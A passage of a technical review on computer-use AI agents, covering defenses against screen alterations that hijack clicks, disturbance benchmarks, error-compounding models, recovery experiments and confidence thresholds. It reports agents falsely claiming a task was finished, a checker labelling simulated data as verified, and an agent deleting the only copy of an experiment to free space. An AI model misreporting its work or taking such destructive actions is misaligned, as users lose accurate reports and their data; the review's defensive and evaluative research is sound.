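If any comparison fails, the software discards the click and the agent looks at the screen again. The first comparison would normally catch the reordered list and the moving panel, and the second would catch the update dialog even if it opened away from the button.

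Xu designed the check to stop malicious programs from redirecting an agent's clicks by altering the screen after the agent has looked at it. The check intercepted the click in all 180 trials with visible alterations. It raised no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack and added less than 0.1 seconds per action.

Those 30 trials are weak evidence about false alarms. None occurred, but the true rate could still be nearly 10%. The screens also barely changed, with less than 0.04% of the pixels differing, a fifth of the amount needed to stop a click. Xu's calibration covered ordinary background activity such as a blinking cursor and an updating clock, but the paper reports no false-alarm test with live dashboards, videos or harmless notifications. In the attack trials, a banner of 380 by 90 pixels in the corner of the screen changed 1.1% of the pixels. A chat notification of that size would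 therefore also stop the click, even if it covered nothing the agent needed.

Su and colleagues tested the check under more varied conditions. On OSWorld, success was about the same with the check (67.3%) as without it (66.3%). The check added 1.4 seconds to each checked click, far more than Xu measured. On 49 changing web tasks, success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with the check. It fell most on live dashboards, from 19 of 27 runs to 14, and on short notifications, from 11 of 30 runs to 6. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to harmless refreshes, which a pixel comparison can't distinguish from changes that matter.

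The size of the loss is uncertain. When Su and colleagues rebuilt the ordinary two-second wait in their own software and ran it without the check, it also scored 33.3%. They were also comparing Xu's method with their own rival system. Still, their dashboard results fit the way the check works, because a panel that refreshes every few seconds can cause the check to repeatedly block clicks on a button that never moves.

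Their alternative, NightWatch, uses a 0.8-billion-parameter model to check whether a change affects the intended action. In a color-matching game, the swatches rotated during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce a click on the cyan one. The model flagged the target as gone, and the software canceled the click, which would have hit orange. The success rate on the changing web tasks was 44.2% with NightWatch. Because the system also interrupts outdated reasoning and adjusts the wait after each action, this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the recheck.

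Looking again also delays the action, because the agent has to decide again. Chen and Wang found that restarting the model added up to 6.1 seconds. When the balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second, the original click always hit, but a restarted decision always came too late. When the balloon jumped once and then stayed put, restarting worked in 99 of 100 trials. A second look therefore suits a dialog or a list that has finished loading better than a target that keeps moving. For a moving target, updating only the click's position is faster, but Chen and Wang wrote their updates separately for each kind of task. A new position also wouldn't help when a dialog has appeared and the agent must first decide how to answer it.

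Xu's check misses invisible changes because it compares only images and window titles. A web page can change what a button does without changing how it looks. In 45 trials of such changes, the check stopped one click, and only because of unrelated flicker in the browser. Harmless software can cause the same problem, for instance when a user's login expires but the page looks the same. Xu suggests also comparing the page's underlying structure, which would reveal some of these changes but not those that happen only on a remote server.

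### Pop-ups, resized screens and competing windows

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with ordinary disturbances during normal tasks. It applies nine disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, giving 3,321 combinations of task and disturbance. Five affect what the agent sees: pop-ups, a different resolution, marks on the screen, subtitles and overlapping windows. Two imitate unexpected operations: an accidental click and a minimized application. The last two are a lost network connection and a request to log in.

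Sun and colleagues report that even minor disturbances can substantially reduce task success. In their examples, the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on pop-ups that did not cover its target, missed buttons after the resolution changed, and worked in the wrong window when several were open. After an accidental click had opened a menu, it switched to the menu instead of continuing with the file it was creating. When a window closed unexpectedly, it mistook this for the result of its own last action, which is a change misreading.

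*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that agents performed substantially worse when permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts interrupted live tasks on Android phones. *GUI-Robust* (2025) covers seven kinds of anomaly, but it uses recorded screens and accepts only one sequence of actions per task. An agent can therefore lose points for dismissing a pop-up in a different but valid way, so the score does not measure how much anomalies reduce task success.

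Su and colleagues cite a 47% drop in task success from pop-ups. That figure comes from a 2025 paper by Zhang, Yu and Yang on pop-ups designed as attacks, so it is a poor estimate of the harm done by an ordinary battery warning.

Success in these tests can also fall for reasons other than stale observations. A pop-up makes the screenshot stale only if it appears after the screenshot is taken. One that is already in the screenshot tests whether the agent can read a cluttered screen. AgentHijack also stops each run after 15 steps, so an agent that spends three steps dealing with a disturbance may run out of steps and fail even though it read every screen correctly.

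## How a misreading spreads through a task

EvoCUA-32B, an open model built to operate computers, had to order one trophy for each category in an office awards ceremony. The document on the screen listed ten categories, but the model counted nine and ordered nine trophies. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) gives this run as an example of a misread detail. The agent had found the right document, but once it entered the wrong number, accurate clicking could not make the order correct.

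Many misreadings have no such consequences. An agent that reads "Mira" as "Mina" on one screenshot may read it correctly on the next, before it has typed anything. The task failure rate therefore depends on both the number of misreadings and what happens after each one.

### Multiplying the chances

The simplest estimate of the risk in a long task comes from multiplication. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, then

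P(all N steps right) = p^N

Wang and colleagues use this formula as a baseline. They calculate that at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

The formula gives unrealistic results when p comes from the wrong test. On Desktop-Delta Bench, where models put shuffled screenshots in order, the best model succeeded about 65% of the time. With p = 0.65, an agent would complete ten steps without a mistake 1.3% of the time, and 30 steps about twice in a million attempts. Yet the leading agents complete more than 85% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, and Hu and colleagues put a typical OSWorld task at about 30 tool calls. For the formula to give 85% over 30 steps, p would have to be 99.5%.

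The calculation has four premises:

1. The test that supplied p measures what the agent does at each step.
2. Every error ruins the task.
3. The agent never repairs an error.
4. An error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next.

The 1.3% score is invalid because the test involves putting screenshots in order, which a working agent never has to do with its own screenshots. The score also comes from a different model than the best OSWorld results.

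Even with a better value of p, the other premises would make the estimate inaccurate. An agent can misread an advertisement beside the form it is filling in without affecting the task. If it clears the badge form by accident, it can type the name again. In both cases the run contains an error and still succeeds, so p^N underestimates the success rate. A successful run can also contain an error that did lasting damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room. The automatic check still scored the task as solved.

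Longer tasks offer a rough test of the formula. An agent that completes 85% of 30-step tasks should complete 0.85^10, or about 20%, of 300-step tasks. OSWorld 2.0 has tasks of about that length, and a public leaderboard that Hu and colleagues consulted in September 2026 lists a best full-completion rate of 44.3%. The tasks and agents differ, so this doesn't refute the formula by itself, but it suggests that compounding error rates from short tasks is a poor way to predict success on long ones.

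### When errors come in clusters

There is more data on the independence premise than on the others. Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs on programming, terminal and science tasks, and released some of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE. They call the terminal tasks "computer use", but in those tasks the agents type commands and read printed output rather than screenshots. The figures below therefore illustrate how errors accumulate but don't measure how often agents misread screens.

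In this study, a step is wrong if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong given the evidence available at the time, and it leads away from every path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run. They agreed fairly well on its position, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the remaining steps, the researchers checked and standardized labels from earlier datasets.

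In the terminal runs, 5.3% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 58.1% of steps that followed a wrong one. For programming tasks, the rates were 3.0% and 40.4%.

These two numbers are enough for a simple model in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was right. After a wrong step in the terminal, the next one is right 41.9% of the time. It follows that

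long-run share of wrong steps = 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.419) ≈ 11%

average length of a series of wrong steps = 1 / 0.419 ≈ 2.4

share of 20-step runs without an error = (1 − 0.053)^20 ≈ 34%

The last line assumes that the first step is no riskier than a step after a correct one. If 11% of steps were wrong and the errors were independent, only about 9% of 20-step runs would have no errors (0.888^20). When errors cluster, roughly the same number fall in fewer runs, so more runs have no errors and the affected runs have more errors each.

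A step can be eleven times as likely to be wrong after a mistake even if no mistake causes another, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the agent gets 63% of its steps wrong in one run in six, where the task is very hard, and only 1% wrong in the other five, and that errors within each run are independent. Across all runs, a step would then be wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.4% of the time after a wrong one. These rates almost exactly match those Rahman and colleagues found. But in this scenario about 68% of 20-step runs would contain no error, twice as many as in the simple model.

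Catching the first mistake prevents several others only if it causes them. If mistakes occur together because some tasks are too hard, catching the first one achieves little, and the agent's owner would do better to leave those tasks to a person.

Both explanations probably contribute. Wang and colleagues warn that task difficulty may explain part of the clustering in observational studies like this one. They also cite an experiment in which Sinha and others gave a model the knowledge and plan it needed but inserted wrong answers into the record of its earlier work. The model's later answers became less accurate, and task difficulty can't explain the drop because the researchers had added the errors themselves.

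The labels may also exaggerate the effect. If an agent adopts a hopeless plan and follows it for five steps, all five may be labeled wrong even though the agent made only one mistake. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort the mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. Two model judges agreed only moderately on this distinction (kappa 0.64), so the exact percentages are uncertain.

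### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

After a mistake, an agent can take correct steps and still fail. For example, it may wrongly enter nine trophies and then fill in the delivery address correctly. Rahman and colleagues found that the final step, judged by itself, was correct in 84.1% of the failed programming and terminal runs. How often correct steps follow wrong ones is therefore a poor measure of recovery.

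Wang and colleagues offer a model that keeps track of the run's condition. A run is clean, contaminated by an uncorrected error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated:

| From \ to | Clean | Contaminated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
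| Clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the trophy task, the run becomes contaminated when the agent miscounts the categories as nine. It becomes clean again if the agent recounts and corrects the quantity, and it fails if the agent submits an order it can't cancel.

The values that Wang and colleagues chose, q = 3% and b = 5%, are illustrative and don't come from data. With no recovery, about a tenth of runs have not failed after 100 steps. With r = 25%, about six tenths have not. Varying the inputs shows how the recovery rate compares with the error rate:

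| New errors per step (q) | Recovery per step (r) | Failure per step (b) | Not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 5% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 5% | 31% |
| 3% | 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 3% | 25% | 5% | 64% |
| 3% | 25% | 50% | 14% |

Halving the error rate here helps exactly as much as giving the agent a 5% chance per step of repairing its mistake. To match a 25% recovery rate without any recovery, the agent would have to make errors in fewer than 0.6% of steps, a fivefold reduction.

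Recovery has this effect because an error causes failure only if the agent doesn't repair it first. The chance that failure comes first is b / (b + r). With b = 5%, it is 100% without recovery, 50% with r = 5%, and about 17% with r = 25%. So at r = 25%, about a sixth as many errors lead to failure as without recovery, even if the agent makes just as many.

This advantage shrinks when runs fail quickly. In the last row of the table, a contaminated run has a 50% chance of failing at every step, and a 25% recovery rate only raises the share of surviving runs from 5% to 14%. Editing a draft resembles the rows with b = 5%, because the agent has many steps to notice a wrong figure. Pressing "Send" or "Delete" leaves almost no time for repair, so the agent has to catch the misreading before it acts.

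A run that has not failed may still be contaminated. With r = 25%, 58% of runs are clean after 100 steps and another 6% carry an uncorrected error. If the agent reports that it has finished at that point, those 6% will be failures.

How often agents recover seems to depend heavily on the feedback they get. In runs where Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake, the agent still solved the task 30.5% of the time. Programming agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, and the researchers attribute this recovery to failing tests and error messages. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong, but solved the task only 19% of the time. Most graphical interfaces have nothing like a test suite. A shop's order form, for example, will normally accept either nine trophies or ten, so it won't show the agent that it misread the quantity.

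Wang and colleagues studied how errors spread in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 60 of those no agent acted on the contradiction. In one run, a checking agent noted that distances to some gyms were only simulated but still reported the gyms as verified.

The study also classified how each failure began, and found that ten began when an agent misread or dropped something it had been shown. Those errors took a median of 8.5 steps to surface, compared with 5 for invented facts, though ten cases are too few to be sure of the difference. A language model did all the labelling, and no human checked it. The paper also found that no response ever fully removed an error, which is less surprising given that the researchers examined only failures and traced each back to an error that had survived to the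 end.

### How long an error stays hidden on a desktop

Hu and colleagues studied the same process in agents that operate graphical applications. They built long tasks by joining shorter ones, so that a value found in one application becomes the input for work in another. A program first carried out each task to establish the correct value at every stage. Six agents then attempted 100 of these tasks, and people examined 619 failed runs, using the correct values as a reference. Hu and colleagues defined the root cause of a failure as the earliest action that met two conditions. The agent never undid the action, and it could still have completed the task if it had not taken it.

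This is a stricter standard than listing every error in a failed run, and it bears on the question of whether misreadings cause failures or merely accompany them. Five of the study's twelve categories correspond at least partly to screen-reading errors:

| Root cause | Share of failures | Kind of screen-reading error |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or overlooked detail | 5.8% | State misreading |
| Misjudged page, application or tool state | 8.0% | State misreading |
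| Right target, but the action landed elsewhere | 6.0% | Pointing error, or typing into the wrong field |
| Misjudged progress | 9.7% | Sometimes a change misreading |
| Action without the intended effect | 12.6% | Sometimes a change misreading |

Errors of this kind started about 20% of the failures on a narrow reading, or 42% if every case in the table counts. Even 42% is far below the 89% of failed OSWorld tasks in which Choi and colleagues' judge found a misread screen. The agents and tasks differ, but such a gap is expected if many misreadings occur in runs that have already gone wrong. The new figures are also somewhat uncertain. Four of the six agents could use a command line, so not all of their information came from screenshots, and the published agreement figures cover whether a run succeeded, not which error started the failure.

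In 602 of the 619 failures, the error became evident before the run ended, but only after a median of 17 steps. In 361 of those 602 (60%), the evidence first appeared at the last step. This is partly because the root cause in 12.7% of cases was that the agent ran out of steps, which can't be seen until the end. But 78.1% of the errors took at least three steps to show, so a check that only compares the screens before and after each action would miss many of them.

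In one run with such a delay, the user had asked for his usual order from the restaurant Sweetgreen. At step 3, the model Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history, which would have shown what he normally buys. It continued anyway, and the mistake surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. By then it no longer had the screenshot from step 3, because all the agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots.

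In another run, EvoCUA-32B tried to type a command in a terminal window, but the text never arrived. The window showed an empty prompt throughout, which means that the terminal was idle. The agent thought the command was still running and chose to wait 96 times in a row, until it had used up its steps. It repeated the same state misreading on every new screenshot. A longer memory might have helped Kimi-K3, but it would not have helped EvoCUA-32B, which needed to question its interpretation of the current screen.

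### Taking over after the mistake

To measure recovery, Hu and colleagues replayed each failed run up to the root cause, or to a point 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps later, and repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. The agent that had made the error then continued for up to 100 more steps, with the record of its own actions but no warning about the error. They used a model to judge from the agent's written reasoning whether the agent noticed a problem in the earlier work. A task counted as completed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

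| Agent | Noticed the error (lowest and highest rate) | Completed from the error itself | From 10 steps later | From 20 steps later | From 25 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 25.5% | 18.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 11.6% | 7.4% | 23.1% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 7.7% | 0.0% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
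| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No agent completed much more than a quarter of the tasks from any starting point, even with three attempts. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the shorter source tasks when it started afresh, but this comparison makes recovery look worse than it is, because the restarted tasks are longer and the agent had already failed each of them once. A fresh attempt at the same long tasks would be a fairer baseline.

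Completion doesn't decline steadily with distance from the error. It drops between 20 and 25 steps, when the screenshot of the original mistake leaves the agent's memory. Hu and colleagues suggest that the agent can then see that something is wrong but not how it happened. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Few failures by the strongest agents were available, and GPT-5.5 had only 69 test cases across all six distances. Claude's fall from 7.7% to zero could reflect a single task. The later starting points also include only failures whose evidence appeared late, so the mix of tasks changes with distance.

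Runs in which the agent noticed a problem succeeded only slightly more often than the others, at 15.6% versus 12.2% averaged over the six agents. Agents often recognized that something was wrong but left the bad value unchanged or corrected it in only one of the places it had reached. Recovery in the three-state model therefore has to require correction as well as detection. If the agent has copied a wrong quantity into an order, an email and a spreadsheet, the run isn't clean until the agent has corrected all three.

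*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu et al., 2026) ran a similar test on shorter desktop tasks. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, contains 1,216 cases drawn from failed OSWorld runs. Each agent takes over a partly completed task 0, 1, 3 or 5 steps after an error.

| Agent | Noticed the error | Success from 0 steps | From 1 step | From 3 steps | From 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |
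| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3% | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.9% | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% |

Here success does fall with distance, by roughly 40% to 60% between the first and last starting points. The paper describes the zero point inconsistently, once as the state just after the wrong action and once as a run-up without any error. If the second description is correct, the difference between the first two success columns is the immediate drop in success caused by the error, about 8 points for OpenCUA-32B.

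The two rows for GPT-5.1 compare it with and without Jedi-7B, a small model that finds the position of an element while GPT-5.1 decides what to do. Adding Jedi-7B barely changed how often the agent noticed errors, but it more than doubled the success rate at every distance. Noticing an error helps little if the agent can't act on it, for example because it can't accurately click the menu it needs to reopen. The improvement isn't specific to recovery, though, since accurate pointing helps with all the remaining steps of a task.

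Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples that begin with an error and end with a verified repair. The model then detected, on average, 35.2% of the errors in its own earlier failures, up from 19.9%. Training on a similar amount of successful work from the same tasks raised the rate only to 23.6%, so the repair examples helped beyond the extra practice. The model still fully recovered in only 1.9% of tasks, up from 0.2%.

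### Passing one run and failing the next

Small differences early in a run could also explain why an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 attempt OSWorld tasks ten times each, using the Agent S3 framework. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once (Pass@10) but only about 36% every time (Pass^10), so the outcome varied between runs for about 42% of the tasks.

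Most of the variation comes from a subset of tasks, because a given agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails on many of the others. In a separate set of three runs per task, GPT-5 had an average success rate of 57.6%. If every task had had that same chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all three runs on about 19% of them (0.576³), but it did so on 45.4%.

Results may differ between runs because models choose their words partly at random. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness for three smaller models by always taking the most probable output and by preventing other requests on the server from affecting the calculation. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. It fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, perhaps because a model without randomness repeats its bad choices.

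Even without this randomness, OpenCUA solved 25.9% of tasks in an average run but only 18.0% in all three runs. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can behave differently only if its input changes, for example if a page loads a moment later or a screenshot shows a menu halfway open. Misreadings could contribute to the inconsistency, because a tiny difference in the screenshot may be enough to turn a correct reading into a wrong one.

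The researchers tested two other causes on larger models, by making cosmetic changes to the desktop and by rewriting the instructions to remove ambiguity. The figures are the shares of tasks that each model solved in all three runs (Pass^3):

| Model | Ordinary runs | Cosmetic changes | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 41.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
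| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 35.5% | 38.2% |

The cosmetic changes did not alter how to do the task, so any drop in performance they cause must come from how the agent responds to what it sees. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, and Kimi's performance was almost unchanged. The test may understate the effect because one of the three runs in each comparison still used the ordinary desktop.

Clearer instructions made a larger difference for all three models. Part of that gain may be artificial, because the researchers used the grading program to decide what to clarify, and a real user has no such program. Still, the result suggests that much of the inconsistency comes from agents interpreting the task differently and would remain even if they read every screen correctly.

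None of these experiments recorded whether the agent had misread anything. Researchers could find out by comparing what the agent reported seeing in a successful run and a failed run of the same task, at the first step where the two diverge. If the agent described identical screens differently, perception would be the likely cause. If it described them the same way but chose different actions, the cause would be planning.

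An agent that repairs its mistakes should give more consistent results, whatever causes its runs to diverge. Bu and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two datasets of equal size. One came from ordinary runs, and the other also drew on runs that deliberately explored errors and ways to recover. The second dataset raised average success on OSWorld from 18.1% to 21.4%, and the share of tasks solved in all four runs from 8.6% to 14.1%.

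## Confidence thresholds for acting, asking or stopping

Agents repair few of their own mistakes, even when they notice that something is wrong, so holding back a doubtful action is often better than relying on a repair afterwards. An agent can do this with a confidence threshold. It estimates how likely its next action is to be right, and if the estimate is below the threshold, it looks again, asks a person or stops. Most of the research discussed here concerns pointing errors, because a program can easily check thousands of clicks against boxes marking the correct targets.

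### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a confidence score ranks correct clicks above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct click has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random confidence scores have an AUROC of 0.5.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the clicks it makes with 90% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort N clicks into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

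ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of clicks in group g. An ECE of 0.25 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 25 percentage points on average.

A score can be good by one measure and bad by the other. Suppose two agents each make ten clicks, five right and five wrong:

| | Confidence in the right clicks | Confidence in the wrong clicks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
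| Agent C | 99% | 97% | 1 | 0.49 |
| Agent D | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. Agent C ranks its clicks perfectly but is far too confident in the wrong ones. Its owner can correct this with some labelled examples, which show that clicks scored 97% are wrong and clicks scored 99% are right. Agent D is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten clicks the same score, so its owner can't use the score to decide which clicks to check, and adjusting the score wouldn't change that.

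### When asking is worth the cost

Let p be the chance that the next click is wrong, L the cost of a wrong click and q the cost of asking. If the person always gives the right answer, acting costs pL on average and asking costs q. The agent should therefore act only if

pL < q, or p < q / L

With q = 1 and L = 20, the limit is 5%. Agent C would estimate its chance of error at 1% to 3%, so it would make all ten clicks. Five would be wrong, for a total loss of 5 × 20 = 100. If it had asked every time, the total loss would have been 10. The rule only works if p is close to the true probability of error.

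An irreversible action needs a stricter limit because the agent cannot repair a mistake. In the three-state model with a 25% chance of repair per step, about one error in six led to failure. If a failure carries a penalty of 20 and a repair a penalty of 1, the average penalty for a wrong click is 20/6 + 5/6 ≈ 4.2, and the limit is about 24%. For a "Send" button that allows no repair, the full penalty of 20 applies and the limit is 5%. If the button next to the target deletes every badge on file, with a penalty of 1,000, the limit is 0.1%. The agent also has to recognize which actions are irreversible, because if it misreads "Delete" as "Archive", it will apply the wrong limit.

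If the person can also be wrong, with probability r, the expected loss from asking is q + rL, and the limit becomes q/L + r. With r = 4%, about the lowest average error rate in the string-comparison study, the limit rises from 5% to 9% because asking is less useful.

Looking again may be better than asking. Suppose the chance of error, p, is 10% and the loss from a wrong action, L, is 20. Acting then has an expected loss of 2, while asking has a loss of 1. If zooming in adds a loss of 0.1 and reduces the chance of error to 2%, zooming in and then acting has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.5, the lowest of the three. Stopping makes sense when nobody is available to answer, and its loss is the value of the unfinished task.

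### Where the confidence comes from

There are four main sources:

| Source | How it produces a score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Combine the probabilities the model gave to each piece of its answer | Access to those probabilities |
| Repeated clicks | Send the same request several times and measure how far the clicks spread | Several model calls per click |
| Internal activations | Train a small classifier to tell the activations behind right clicks from those behind wrong ones | The model's weights and labelled clicks |
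| The model's own statement | Ask it for a number | A slightly longer answer or a second call |

Each source of confidence estimates has a weakness. Token probabilities measure uncertainty about digits rather than screen positions, so a model that splits its probability between x = 1199 and x = 1200 can seem uncertain even though the two clicks are one pixel apart. Comparing repeated click predictions doesn't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. A classifier trained on one model's activations works only for that model.

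A model's stated confidence is often much too high. In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured an expected calibration error between 0.48 and 0.63 for three small models on ScreenSpot-Pro. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest calibration error and was right about 27% of the time, which implies that its stated confidence averaged around 90%.

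According to Kumar and colleagues, OpenAI no longer provides token probabilities for its reasoning models, Anthropic never has, and Google switched them off for Gemini 3. None of the three gives access to activations. Users of these companies' models can therefore estimate confidence only by comparing repeated clicks or by asking the model how confident it is.

### SafeGround: from repeated clicks to a threshold

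Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, combine a measure of how far repeated clicks spread with a statistical method for choosing the threshold. The procedure needs no access to the model's internals:

1. The model answers the same request ten times, with some randomness in its output.
2. The software divides the screenshot into squares 14 pixels wide and calculates each square's share of the ten clicks. It keeps only squares with more than 30% of the fullest square's share and joins neighboring ones into regions. Each region's score S is the average share of its squares.
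3. It calculates an uncertainty U from the scores of the regions.
4. If U is at or below a threshold τ, the agent clicks. Otherwise it hands the decision to a stronger model or declines to act.

For M regions in descending order of score, with wᵢ = Sᵢ / (S₁ + … + S_M), the uncertainty combines three measures:

ambiguity = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁

entropy = −(Σ wᵢ log wᵢ) / log M

dispersion = 1 − Σ wᵢ²

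U = 0.6 × dispersion + 0.2 × entropy + 0.2 × ambiguity

Ambiguity is high when the two leading regions have similar scores. Entropy and dispersion are high when the clicks are spread across several regions. If there is only one region, ambiguity is 1 − S₁, with a minimum of 0.1, and the other two terms contribute nothing.

Suppose seven of the ten clicks fall in one square on "Create badge" and three in one square on "Clear form". Ambiguity is then 0.43, entropy 0.88 and dispersion 0.42, so U ≈ 0.51. If the split is eight to two, the smaller group falls below the 30% cutoff, so the measure ignores it and U drops to 0.04. U can also be too high, because the measure uses each group's average share of clicks per square. If eight clicks spread evenly over four neighboring squares of a wide button and the other two land in a single square elsewhere, both groups get the same score and U is 0.7,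 although 80% of the clicks agree.

The threshold comes from calibration examples, which are screenshots with known targets. For each candidate τ, the software counts the n clicks it would accept and the X of those that are wrong. X/n could be low by luck, so it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate:

R_upper(τ) = the largest R for which Pr(Bin(n, R) ≤ X) ≥ δ

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n clicks if each is wrong with probability R, and δ is 5%. The software chooses the largest τ whose upper bound is no higher than the target α. The promised guarantee is

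Pr(error rate among accepted clicks ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With a 5% target and 100 accepted clicks, one error is acceptable because the upper bound on the error rate is 4.7%. Two errors are too many because they raise the bound to 6.2%. Stricter targets require much more data. Even with no errors, a 5% limit requires 59 accepted clicks, and the 0.1% limit for the button that deletes every badge requires 2,995.

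### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the later clicks come from the same mix of screens and instructions, so it does not cover a web shop if the threshold was set on office software. It also applies only to the average error rate. An overall rate of 5% could be 1% for labelled buttons and 20% for small icons.

The proof also has a gap, because it covers a single threshold fixed in advance, while the algorithm tries one threshold for every calibration example and keeps the largest that passes. With so many tries, a threshold can pass by luck, so the true chance of exceeding the target may be higher than 5%. Choosing the threshold on one half of the calibration data and testing it on the other half would close the gap. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which repeated the random split 100 times, the average error rate among accepted clicks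 stayed below the target, but the average doesn't show how many individual splits exceeded the target.

The experiments used six small models on ScreenSpot-Pro, with a fifth of the data for calibration in the tests that passed doubtful clicks to Gemini 3 Pro:

| Model | AUROC of U | Accuracy alone | With Gemini, 34% target | With Gemini, 46% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 0.753 | 52.4% | 58.7% | 53.2% |
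| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 0.779 | 45.7% | 55.2% | 51.4% |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 0.816 | 40.8% | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.802 | 41.6% | 53.7% | 50.4% |
| Holo1.5-3B | 0.806 | 45.5% | 53.4% | 49.3% |
| GTA1-7B | 0.634 | 46.9% | Not attainable | 53.1% |

The spread of clicks ranked errors better than token probabilities did, by 0.02 to 0.05 in AUROC, for the four models whose token probabilities were available. The spread worked least well for GTA1-7B, possibly because its answers vary little. Wang and colleagues warn that spread is less informative for such models.

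The strictest target in the table still allows 34% of accepted clicks to be wrong. Wang and colleagues explain that some wrong clicks have such low uncertainty that no threshold can separate them from right ones, so their tests start at the lowest target that can be met. An agent with a 5% error limit would therefore have to refer almost every click in this software to someone else. The calibration step does at least reveal this before anyone relies on the agent.

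All five feasible combinations at the 34% target beat Gemini alone, which scored 53.3%, but two did so by less than half a point. The prompt probably lowered Gemini's score, because it asked for pixel coordinates instead of the grid Gemini normally uses. *POINTS-GUI-G* lists the same model at 72.7%. With a better prompt, sending every click to Gemini might have beaten all the combinations, though at a higher price.

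### HyperClick: training a model to state its confidence

Calling a model ten times per click is slow, so Zhang and colleagues trained one to give a position and a confidence in a single answer. Their system, HyperClick, earns a reward for hitting the target and another for stating a confidence ĉ close to a desired value C:

reward for confidence = 1 − (ĉ − C)²

Outside the target's box, C is 0. Inside, it follows a bell curve around the center:

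C = exp(−½ [(x − x₀)²/σₓ² + (y − y₀)²/σᵧ²])

where (x₀, y₀) is the center, σₓ is a quarter of the box's width and σᵧ a quarter of its height.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 7-billion-parameter version was 48.2% accurate and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.249. Its ECE would have been about 0.42 if it had kept the roughly 90% average confidence of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so higher accuracy explains only part of the improvement. But a calibration error of about 25 percentage points is still far too large for a 5% limit.

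Zhang and colleagues describe the trained confidence as a way to rank clicks. It isn't meant to be a probability, so it still has to be converted into one using labelled examples. For instance, the "Create badge" button is 120 pixels wide, so a click 50 pixels from its center works, but the desired confidence for that click is only 0.25. An agent that treated this number as a probability would ask about a click that was certain to succeed.

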